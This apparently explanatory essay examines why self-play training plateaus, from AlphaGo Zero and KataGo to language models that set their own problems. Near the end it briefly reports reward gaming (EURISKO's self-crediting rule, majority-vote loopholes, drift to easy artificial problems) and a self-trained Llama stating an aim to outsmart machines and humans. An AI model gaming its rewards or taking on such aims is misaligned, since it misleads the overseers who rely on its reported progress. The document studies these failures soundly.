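The smaller network had 20 residual blocks, groups of layers with a shortcut that lets information skip past them. In three days it played 4.9 million games and completed 700,000 training steps. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, with two hours of thinking time for each side. It used 4 of Google's AI chips in that match, and AlphaGo Lee used 48.

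Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It was stronger at first and always predicted professionals' moves better, getting 54% right compared with 49% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Self-play kept producing games of a higher standard, while the collection of human games was fixed.

The larger network had 40 blocks and also began with random play. In 40 days it trained for 3.1 million steps and played 29 million games, or about 725,000 a day, less than half the daily rate of the short run. It then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used nearly the same method but had started from human games, and it had won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals.

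In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. The gap between Zero and Master implies that Zero would score about 87% against Master, close to its result in their match.

The tournament also included AlphaGo Zero's network without search, which simply played the move it rated most probable. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, a little below AlphaGo Fan. Search therefore added 2,130 points, which the Elo formula converts to odds of about 200,000 to 1. Those odds are too long to confirm in direct matches, and the estimate depends on results against programs of intermediate strength. Still, even after 29 million games, the network had learned only part of what the search could find.

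### From over a thousand points a day to seventeen

In the short training run, AlphaGo Zero's games after three hours resembled those of a human beginner, who greedily tries to capture stones. By 19 hours, they showed the basics of keeping groups alive and controlling territory, and at 70 hours they involved several battles across the board at once. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later.

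The 40-day run passed AlphaGo Lee's level at about day 3 and reached Master's at day 21. Together with the tournament ratings, these dates give a rough picture of the curve:

| Part of the 40-day run | Elo rating | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| Start to day 3 | below 0 to about 3,740 | over 1,200 |
| Day 3 to day 21 | about 3,740 to 4,860 | about 62 |
| Day 21 to day 40 | about 4,860 to 5,185 | about 17 |

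These rates are approximate, partly because the program had 0.4 seconds per move in the games used for DeepMind's learning curve and five seconds in the final tournament. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, one reader of DeepMind's graph placed the bend near AlphaGo Lee's level. He saw only slow improvement after about day 15, with two small jumps around days 33 and 36.

Part of the fall from over 1,200 points a day to 17 comes from measuring the gains by day. Between day 3 and day 21, the total number of games grew about sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings, so each doubling brought about 400 points. Between day 21 and day 40, the total not quite doubled, and the gain was about 350 points per doubling. The gain per doubling therefore fell only slightly, but each doubling took about twice as long as the one before.

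The model from the first section, C = E^r, behaves the same way. If capability C means the odds of beating a fixed opponent, a gain of 350 to 400 points per doubling multiplies it by 7.5 to 10. That puts r at about 3, far above the threshold of 1. Progress still did not accelerate, because a stronger AlphaGo Zero played better games but did not play more of them per day, which would have required DeepMind to add computers. This estimate uses only three rough points, and a smooth line through them could hide a ceiling that began to take effect in the last two weeks. DeepMind stopped the run at 40 days, so nobody knows whether the next doubling would have brought another 350 points or 50.

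### Was the network too small?

If the network had reached the limit of its capacity, the search would still find better moves, but training the network to predict some of them would make it less accurate on others.

The larger network ended up much stronger than the smaller one, though it is unclear by how much. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the three-day program at "more than 4,000", while a forum post in *MuZero beats AlphaZero* gives about 4,884, read from a later DeepMind graph, and warns that the playing conditions differ. The two runs can't isolate the effect of size, because the larger network also trained for more than four times as many steps, and DeepMind had readjusted its search settings using the network from the first run. Separating size from training time would require training the small network for as long as the large one.

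Tian and colleagues came close to this. Their network also had 20 blocks, and they trained it for 1.5 million steps, about twice as many as in DeepMind's short run. After about a million steps, it was level with an earlier 20-block version of their own program. By the end, it was winning 60% of games against that version, a gain of only about 70 points. Continuing to two million steps brought minimal improvement. This suggests that DeepMind's small network would not have reached 5,185 through longer training alone, but the comparison is indirect because Tian and colleagues' program differed from AlphaGo Zero in several details.

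The 2017 paper contains cleaner evidence that the network matters. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million games, so none had better data. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's design with residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and using one network to predict both moves and winners added about 600 more. The same games can therefore produce players of very different strength, though not all of the gain comes from a better design, because the residual networks also had more layers and the combined network ran faster.

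### Was the search too shallow, or did it run out of lessons?

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move throughout self-play in both runs, so they don't test whether more simulations would have raised its final level. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of simulation count in a much smaller experiment, reported in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They trained AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, on a 9 by 9 board with different numbers of simulations per move and measured how often each version beat a fixed opponent. Their training budget counts the positions evaluated during search, so versions that run more simulations per move get fewer training steps for the same budget.

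| Simulations per move | Win rate at 800 million evaluations | At 2,400 million | At 4,800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 17% | 18% |
| 4 | 61% | 75% | 85% |
| 16 | 57% | 83% | 89% |
| 64 | 15% | 51% | 72% |

With two simulations, the program leveled off at about 18%, and tripling its training from 1,600 to 4,800 million evaluations made no difference, so the search was the limit. With four simulations, it reached 85%, and going from 4 to 16 added only a few points, so something else had become the limit. The version with 64 simulations was still improving when the experiment ended, so its row reflects slow training and is a poor guide to its final level.

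AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations are far above this range, but 19 by 19 Go is also a far harder game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports similar plateaus with 64 and 400 searches per move, so search was probably not the only limit there. It still lists more search as one of four changes worth testing, along with a larger network, fresher games and a longer memory of past games. A small network may be unable to use the better training data that a deeper search provides. If so, increasing only the search or only the network size would achieve little.

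Perhaps the search was deep enough, but each game gave the network fewer corrections to learn from as its own choices came closer to the search's. In the final tournament, the network still rated 2,130 points higher with search than without it. This is evidence against training having reached its fixed point, although the tournament allowed over ten times as much thinking time per move as self-play. The paper gives no such comparison for earlier stages of training, so it is impossible to tell whether the gap was shrinking.

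Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number of simulations still made their final program about 200 points stronger. They conclude that the network's capacity limited the program's strength. This is plausible, but a network that had enough capacity and hadn't finished learning would show the same gain. Their attempt at longer training makes unfinished learning less likely, at least for their settings.

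### Did the training settings slow it down?

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the network's settings. DeepMind used 0.01 for the first 400,000 steps, 0.001 for the next 200,000 and 0.0001 after that. The last cut came after less than a fifth of the long run, around day 8 if the steps were evenly spread. A reply in the forum discussion attributes the jumps near days 33 and 36 to cuts in the learning rate, but the published schedule has no cuts that late.

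A low learning rate could still have slowed the second half, because small updates may leave a network stuck in patterns of play that larger ones would have changed. The two runs can't rule this out, since both followed the same schedule. Tian and colleagues used similar rates for 500,000 training steps each and estimate that 250,000 at each would have done about as well, which suggests that most of the benefit from a given rate comes early. They then continued training to two million steps at a rate ten times lower still, which brought instability and very little gain. They suspect that the games came from nearly identical networks and had become too similar. Nobody in either project reports raising the rate again late in training, which would have been a simple test.

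The 55% rule for replacing the best network may also have mattered. Winning 55% of games corresponds to a lead of 35 points. At 17 points a day, building that lead through real progress would take about two days, and the old network would keep generating the games until then. Some networks would have passed sooner by luck. An updated network exactly as strong as the old one has about a 2% chance of winning more than 220 of 400 games, and the long training run produced more than 70 updated networks a day. When gains are this small, 400 games are barely enough to distinguish improvement from luck.

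### Did the Elo scale hide further progress?

AlphaGo Zero earned the ratings on its learning curve mostly by playing other versions of itself. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ratings too high, and they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the final tournament to tie the scale to human players. Ota and colleagues found that changing which other programs were in the pool could shift a program's rating considerably, even when the program itself stayed the same.

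This could explain the flattening only if the ratings understated late progress, but their known bias is to overstate it. Tian and colleagues point out that a program's rating rises whenever it beats the version just before it, even if it has become worse against older ones. When they used a method that counts results against all versions, they found a drop in strength between steps 300,000 and 400,000 that ordinary ratings had missed. If AlphaGo Zero's curve has the same bias, its true progress was slower than the curve shows. The 89–11 result against Master supports the final level but doesn't test the shape of the curve leading up to it.

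### How far away was perfect play?

The larger network used the same method and became much stronger than the three-day program, so the three-day program had not reached the highest possible level of play in Go. The paper doesn't show that the 40-day program reached it either. A perfect player could not improve by thinking longer, but both AlphaGo Zero and the Facebook program depended heavily on search. Tian and colleagues also tested their network on 100 ladder positions and found that it still made mistakes late in training, even with four times the usual number of simulations.

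One result hints at a limit. Doubling the search helped White far more than Black, and Black's benefit shrank toward zero as the number of simulations rose. The likely reason is the 7.5 points White receives for moving second. If that is slightly more than fair, White wins with correct play, and more search can't help Black against a strong enough White. But White's benefit didn't shrink in the same way, so the program was still missing better moves.

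Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) said there was "no telling" how good such a program could get. Nobody has solved Go on the full board, so the Elo rating of perfect play is unknown. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 could be a few hundred or several thousand points below it.

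## Later Go and chess programs: what set the ceiling

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, but other teams have built Go and chess programs with nearly the same method, and volunteers have trained some of them for years. Researchers have also tried the method on small games that computers can play perfectly. The results suggest that AlphaGo Zero met a capacity ceiling. Its network was probably too small to make good use of so much training, and its play was still well short of perfect.

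### AlphaZero's nine hours of chess

AlphaZero plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how a separate network was trained for each game, starting from random play. For chess, 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated 44 million games in nine hours, while 64 newer chips trained the network for 700,000 steps.

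AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 champion chess program, after 300,000 training steps, or about four hours. When training ended, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The last 400,000 steps therefore seem to have added only about 100 points, although the programs had a minute per move in the match and only a second in the games used to plot the learning curve.

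A flat curve is harder to interpret in chess than in Go because chess allows draws. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale. If a perfect player drew 90% of its games against a strong program and won the rest, it would score 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points. The program's rating would be close to the perfect player's even though it made losing mistakes in one game out of ten. Draws are rare in shogi, where AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against the champion program Elmo, a lead of about 400 points.

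AlphaZero's progress flattened even though it didn't use AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule for replacing networks, so that rule can't fully explain why AlphaGo Zero slowed. A falling learning rate still could, because AlphaZero's learning rate dropped three times during training.

Chess programs have kept improving since then. In its developers' own tests, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19 up to 44 over version 18. The two gains together nearly equal AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8, though the test conditions were different.

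### Years of public training

Volunteers started Leela Chess Zero in January 2018 to reproduce AlphaZero's results, and ran its self-play on their own computers. That spring it finished last in the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship and won only one of its 28 games, when its opponent crashed. It won the championship in 2019 and 2020. By June 2025 it had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself, over 50 times as many as AlphaZero.

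Some of Leela's progress came from changing the network. In 2022 its developers switched from AlphaZero's design to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They now train most of Leela's networks on stored games from earlier self-play. The new networks are much larger than AlphaZero's and reportedly play at grandmaster level while evaluating only one position per move. If a new network can learn more from old games, those games contained useful information that the old network had not learned.

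Even so, Leela has not won the championship since 2020, and it finished third in 2026. Stockfish usually beats it by combining a very fast search with a small neural network, which its developers train partly on Leela's games.

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, shows how much better methods can add. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, write that it was already beating ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of the system, after 513 GPU-days of training. (A GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor.) Three of its changes help explain this:

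- The network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game as well as who will win. Each game then provides 361 further pieces of feedback.
- The program searches deeply on some moves and only briefly on the others, so it finishes more games with the same computing.
- The network receives a map of stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder, so it doesn't have to discover ladders through play.

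By 2022 KataGo had used more than 15,000 GPU-days, and its strongest network had 40 blocks of layers, each 256 channels wide. Its public training run was still going in April 2026, when it adopted a network from outside contributors with the same number of blocks but 768 channels. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation.

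Later KataGo and Leela networks are stronger than the networks of 2017, which shows that the earlier ones did not play perfectly. But each new network differs from the last in size, design and training data, so we can't attribute its extra strength to size alone. To separate these effects, researchers need smaller experiments in which they change one thing at a time.

### Hex on boards of seven sizes

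In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The board can be any size, so researchers can use the game to study how difficulty affects learning. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and played them against one another. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he could also measure how far each version was from perfect play.

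Each network improved from random play and then leveled off, often below perfect play. Jones then picked the strongest version at each level of training compute, regardless of network size. Among these, every tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, until the best networks matched MoHex and stopped improving. The networks that leveled off lower had therefore reached capacity ceilings, while the best had reached the task ceiling. The two kinds of plateau would look much the same on a single network's learning curve, without MoHex or larger networks for comparison.

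Each step up in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, multiplies the computing needed for perfect play by seven and the computing needed to play better than at random by four. On the 9×9 board, Jones's fastest network reached almost perfect play in about three hours on one graphics card. Results from the smaller boards predicted those on the larger ones well.

Jones also found that training can replace search. For each tenfold increase in training, a program on the 9×9 board could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position searched. This makes it harder to say whether AlphaGo Zero had too little search or too small a network, because increasing either could have made it stronger.

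### From exponents to win rates

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros trained networks of many sizes on each game, repeating every run six times.

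They found that playing strength follows a power law, meaning that it grows in proportion to the network's size raised to a fixed exponent. If players i and j have networks with N_i and N_j adjustable settings (parameters), then

expected score of i = 1 / (1 + (N_j / N_i)^α)

The exponent α was 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. With α = 0.88, a network twice as large as its opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.5^0.88), or about 65%. The same formula works for training compute, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games, if each player's network is the best size for its compute budget. Neumann and Gros also converted Jones's results for Hex and got an exponent of roughly 1.3.

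| Advantage over the opponent | Exponent | Score with twice as much | With ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size, Connect Four | 0.88 | 65% | 88% |
| Training computing, Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
| Training computing, Hex | about 1.3 | 71% | 95% |

Jones rounds the 71% to two thirds and compares it with a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. A Hex program may similarly build up a pool of strategies in proportion to its computing. Jones says the agreement between the two figures may be a coincidence, and the 59% for Connect Four and Pentago suggests that it doesn't hold for games in general.

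These computing exponents are values of the returns parameter r, and they are much lower than the rough estimate of 3 for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. That estimate is based on one network during training, whereas the exponents compare networks of the best size for each computing budget. Go is also a different game. Returns measured in one game are therefore a poor guide to returns in another.

In Neumann and Gros's experiments, strength stopped following the power laws only near perfect play. In Connect Four, the largest network came within 10 Elo points of a program that has solved the game. In Pentago, the networks leveled off close to the strength of a nearly perfect opponent that looked up its early moves in a four-terabyte database.

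The two exponents also determine the best network size for a given amount of computing. With ten times the computing, the best size is about four times as large, and the rest goes into longer training. By this rule, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far too small for their training budgets, and DeepMind might have used the same computing better on networks up to 100 times larger. Neumann and Gros found that training should stop long before a network's progress flattens, because a larger network would gain more from the same computing. They see the long, nearly flat ends of both DeepMind learning curves as a possible sign that the networks were too small.

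The two physicists caution that the factor of 100 could be well off, because Go and chess are much more complex than the games they studied and DeepMind's networks had a different design. DeepMind also had a reason to keep its networks small. A larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so it can examine fewer of them in the time allowed. When the physicists gave every Connect Four program the same computing per move, larger networks helped only up to a point. Still, their conclusion agrees with other evidence that size mattered, including ELF OpenGo's small gains from longer training and KataGo's move to wider networks.

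### Games where larger networks did worse

Larger networks don't always play better. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) report that strength in checkers and the African board game Oware rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In Oware, at least, different training settings produced stronger networks, so the original ones had not reached perfect play.

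A likely cause is that players in checkers and Oware keep removing pieces, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions come up very often in training, and networks tend to learn frequent positions first. The correct forecast for a late position is also stable because the game is nearly decided, whereas the correct forecast for an opening position keeps changing as the players improve.

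The largest Oware network became steadily better at judging late positions, but its judgment of early ones improved at first and then got worse. Early positions matter more, because a short search can find the right move in a nearly empty position, while a mistake in the opening can lose the game. This explanation is tentative, and the effect of late positions was harder to see in checkers. Go and chess games don't usually end in such a small set of positions, so this problem is less likely to explain AlphaGo Zero's plateau.

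### What is known about perfect play

Checkers has a known task ceiling. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that two perfect players will always draw. A checkers program that never loses can't improve its result against a perfect opponent, although it might still learn to beat weak players more often.

Chess is probably a draw too, but nobody has proved it. Organizers of matches between top programs choose openings that favor one side, because the usual starting position would lead to too many draws. In the 100-game final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the number of draws between Stockfish and Leela fell from 79 in 2019 to 47 in 2025 because the organizers chose more unbalanced openings. Draw rates therefore depend heavily on the openings and give only a rough idea of how close top programs are to perfect play.

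In Go, computers have solved only very small boards. Erik van der Werf solved the 5×5 board in 2002, showing that Black can win every point. The 9×9 board remains unsolved, but KataGo's developers have built large books of its openings. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the latest edition contains about 70% more data than the previous one, from 2024, yet most of the openings rated as draws are still rated as draws. This suggests that the main lines may be close to perfect play. But the books are not a proof, and the evaluations of some less common moves have changed a lot.

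Even on this small board, KataGo's main networks were well short of perfect. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* started from one of them and trained further on 9×9 games that began from varied positions. After several months on three graphics processors, it was much stronger on that board than the main networks. Training on better-chosen positions had raised a ceiling that might have looked like the limit of the game.

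No one knows how far Go programs are from perfect play on the full 19×19 board, but Hex gives some idea of the difficulty. If the computing needed for perfect Hex play kept growing sevenfold with each board size from 9×9 to 19×19, it would grow by a factor of 7^10, or about 280 million. Jones's three hours on one graphics card would become nearly 100,000 years. Hex is a different game, and ten further board sizes is a very long extrapolation, but a method can clearly master a small board and still be far from perfect on a large one.

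Handicap games measure strength differently. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, a top Korean professional, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Three games are a small sample, but the result suggests a few extra stones can make up for a very large difference in Elo. Elo ratings depend only on who wins, so a player who reliably finishes two points ahead could rate far above its opponent. Today's programs could likewise be thousands of Elo points below perfect play but lose to it by only a few points on the board.

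### Beating KataGo and losing to amateurs

All these ratings come from games between programs that play normally. Wang and colleagues instead trained programs, called adversaries, to find and exploit KataGo's weaknesses. An adversary plays thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. During its search, it can use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

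Their first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers blocked this tactic, a second adversary exploited a more serious flaw. This adversary leads KataGo to form a closed ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

This adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo ran 10 million. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. A single rating cannot describe its strength, since the Elo formula would put it about 540 points above KataGo based on its 95.7% score.

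Expert players can copy the strategy without a computer, and it also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other strong programs. Many of the same researchers tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

KataGo's developer had already begun the first repair in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. KataGo then stopped losing to the original adversary. The second repair alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, the researchers built a strong Go program from a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the usual type of network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods.

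| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo after practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo after further practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each repair failed against a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks still used rings, with small changes in shape that a human player would easily recognize. The adversary that won 91% instead got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, then relied on the rule against repeating a position to prevent KataGo from taking them back.

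The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations but only 4% when it ran 4,096. But that adversary took less than 5% as much computing to train as the program it attacked, and another still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations.

KataGo's rating had risen for years while this flaw remained, probably because both sides in self-play shared it. A program can therefore have a large fault whether its Elo rating is flat or rising. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since changing the type of network did not help. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a way to find attacks with less computing would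 let KataGo practice against many more.

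## Language models trained on problems they set themselves

Self-play works in Go partly because a program can use the rules to score every game correctly with almost no computation. Since 2025, researchers have tried to train language models in a similar way for programming, mathematics and general reasoning. One copy of a model sets problems and another tries to solve them. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. But general reasoning has no equivalent of the rules of Go, so researchers must find another way to judge the answers. They must also find a way to judge whether a problem is worth solving.

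### Problems that a computer can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the programming language Python as the evaluator. A single model plays both parts, and each round has five steps:

1. As proposer, the model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program and records the output. The system discards programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice.
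3. As solver, the model sees part of the task and works out the rest. It predicts the output, finds an input that produces a known output, or writes a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the answer. Any input that produces the right output counts, and a program must also work on hidden examples.
5. Training updates the model on its results in both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

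proposer's reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

The proposer earns a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times. It earns nothing for tasks that the solver always or never gets right. As the solver improves, familiar tasks earn less reward, so the proposer has to write harder ones.

The process began with one program that returned its input unchanged, although the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. Average scores on coding and math tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tasks like those used in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps while the larger two kept improving, which suggests that a model's size limits how far it can improve this way.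 The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems by 1.8 points.

Most of this improvement came from the model learning to solve problems rather than to set better ones. In a test on another 7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role, and the average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4. It rose to 46.8 when they trained the proposer role too, so training the proposer accounted for about a fifth of the gain.

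### A vote in place of a check

Python can't check a math question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the check with a majority vote. They started with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, which the system treats as correct. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is

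1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. Before that penalty, a question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree and nothing if all ten do. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven answers agree and trains the Solver to give the majority answer.

Voting works when wrong answers are scattered. If the Solver is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are all different, the right answer will usually win. If one mistake is more common than the right answer, the vote tends to pick the mistake, and training makes it more common still. R-Zero looks for questions that the Solver answers inconsistently, because the Solver learns most from them, but voting is also least reliable on those questions.

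Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for four rounds and also tried a version in which one model both set and solved the problems. The model's starting score on math tests was 42.6. They used Google's Gemini model to judge how many labels were correct.

| Round | Math score, separate models | Correct labels | Math score, one shared model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
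| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

When separate models wrote and answered the questions, the first round added 5.5 points, the next two added about 1 point together, and the fourth lost 2.6. When one model did both, its score peaked in the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that it was overconfident about questions it had written itself. The project page for *R-Zero* also shows gains slowing after the first round in an 8-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 49.2 to 53.4, 53.8 and 54.7 over three rounds.

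In a separate check with OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63% over the first three rounds. Both judges are language models that make mistakes, so the exact levels are uncertain, but the decline is clear. It happened partly because the questions got harder. The first-round Solver answered 59% of first-round questions correctly, but only 47% of third-round questions.

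Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the only cause of the collapse, and perhaps not the main one. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. However, this comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that larger models just tolerate more errors. It does show that larger models can improve for longer, so the 4-billion-parameter model's collapse in round four is weak evidence about much larger models.

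### What a closed loop can learn

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues from information theory that a training loop in which a model writes both the questions and the answers cannot add information on its own. Once the model has learned what it can from its own output, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself.

AlphaGo Zero could learn from self-play because the rules of Go determine the value of every position, and self-play used computation to work out some of what follows from those rules. A language model can learn from writing programs and formal proofs in the same way. But it can't learn the melting point of an unmeasured compound by questioning itself, unless it can calculate the answer from information it already has.

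In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) say closed loops plateau for two reasons. Factual errors build up when a model trains on unchecked claims, and because the problem-setter and solver know the same things, the questions become simpler and more repetitive. To fix this, they let the problem-setter, called the Challenger, read documents that the solver, called the Reasoner, can't see. The Challenger takes both the question and its answer from a document, and gets the highest reward when the Reasoner answers correctly half the time.

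An early Challenger used a passage about the scale of the solar system to generate a question that asked for the diameter of the Moon. A later one generated a question that asked for the distance to a star that an alien moon exactly covers during an eclipse. The passage contains the answer, but a Reasoner without the passage has to calculate it from the apparent sizes.

Liu and colleagues reran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same models for comparison. The table gives average scores on math and general reasoning tests for two of the four models.

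| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 |

Across all four models, SPICE finished 2.2 to 4.2 points ahead of the better of the two other self-play methods. A more direct test showed that the documents helped: without them, the smaller model reached 40.7 instead of 43.9. SPICE also gained from a better reward for the Challenger. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but used Absolute Zero's reward, the score fell from 44.9 to 40.7. They describe the supply of documents as nearly inexhaustible, but they trained for a fixed 640 steps on 20,000 documents, which is too short to test that claim.

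*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) similarly recommends that a self-training system seek outside information suited to its current ability. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that use a search engine, and reports that they match or beat models trained on human-written questions and answers. In both SPICE and Dr. Zero, the model sets its own problems but gets the facts from outside the loop.

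### Rewards that are too easy to earn

A model that sets its own problems can train on the wrong ones even when its answers are checked perfectly. Bailey, Wen and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 math problems. For each one still unsolved, a Conjecturer wrote a simpler, related problem, and a Solver made eight attempts at each of the two.

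When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on how often the Solver succeeded, its problems became long and artificial. More than 80% eventually required proving that at least one of several statements was true, a form found in fewer than 10% of the original problems. The Solver could prove many of these, so the Conjecturer kept earning rewards, but practicing on them barely helped the Solver with the original problems.

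Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each new problem for clarity and relevance. The Conjecturer's reward is its difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. Adding the Guide kept the new problems close to the originals in form but had less effect on the results. The team fitted a curve to each run and estimated that the loop would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. These estimates can shift by about 1.1 points depending on which data go into the fit, so the Guide's benefit is uncertain.

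Basing new problems on unsolved ones mattered more. With neither that link nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems. The full method's estimated final solve rate was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Both estimates are far below 100%, the highest possible rate if every problem is provable. However, the team chose a type of curve that always levels off, so the fit can estimate where the solve rate would level off but can't show that it does.

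Systems that earn rewards without making real progress are an old problem. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, describes EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981 to write and rate its own rules. One rule earned a nearly perfect usefulness score by adding its name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

Majority voting has a similar loophole, because a model can earn full reward by always giving the same wrong answer. *Co-rewarding* has two versions that make this harder. One compares a model's answers across different wordings of the same question, and the other takes its labels from a slowly changing copy of the model. Using a language model to judge open-ended work does not solve the problem because, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out, the judge's competence then limits the reward.

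A model in such a loop can also lose qualities that its reward doesn't measure. A Llama model trained with the Absolute Zero method occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites evidence that a closed group of self-training agents gradually loses its safety training.

### Loss of variety and model collapse

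R-Zero penalizes repetitive questions, and when Huang and colleagues removed that penalty, the average math score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. But the penalty only compares wording within a batch, so it can miss questions that test the same idea in different words or repeat ones from earlier batches. *R-Diverse* (2026) aims for more genuine variety and reports gains over five rounds, whereas R-Zero usually stalls or declines after three.

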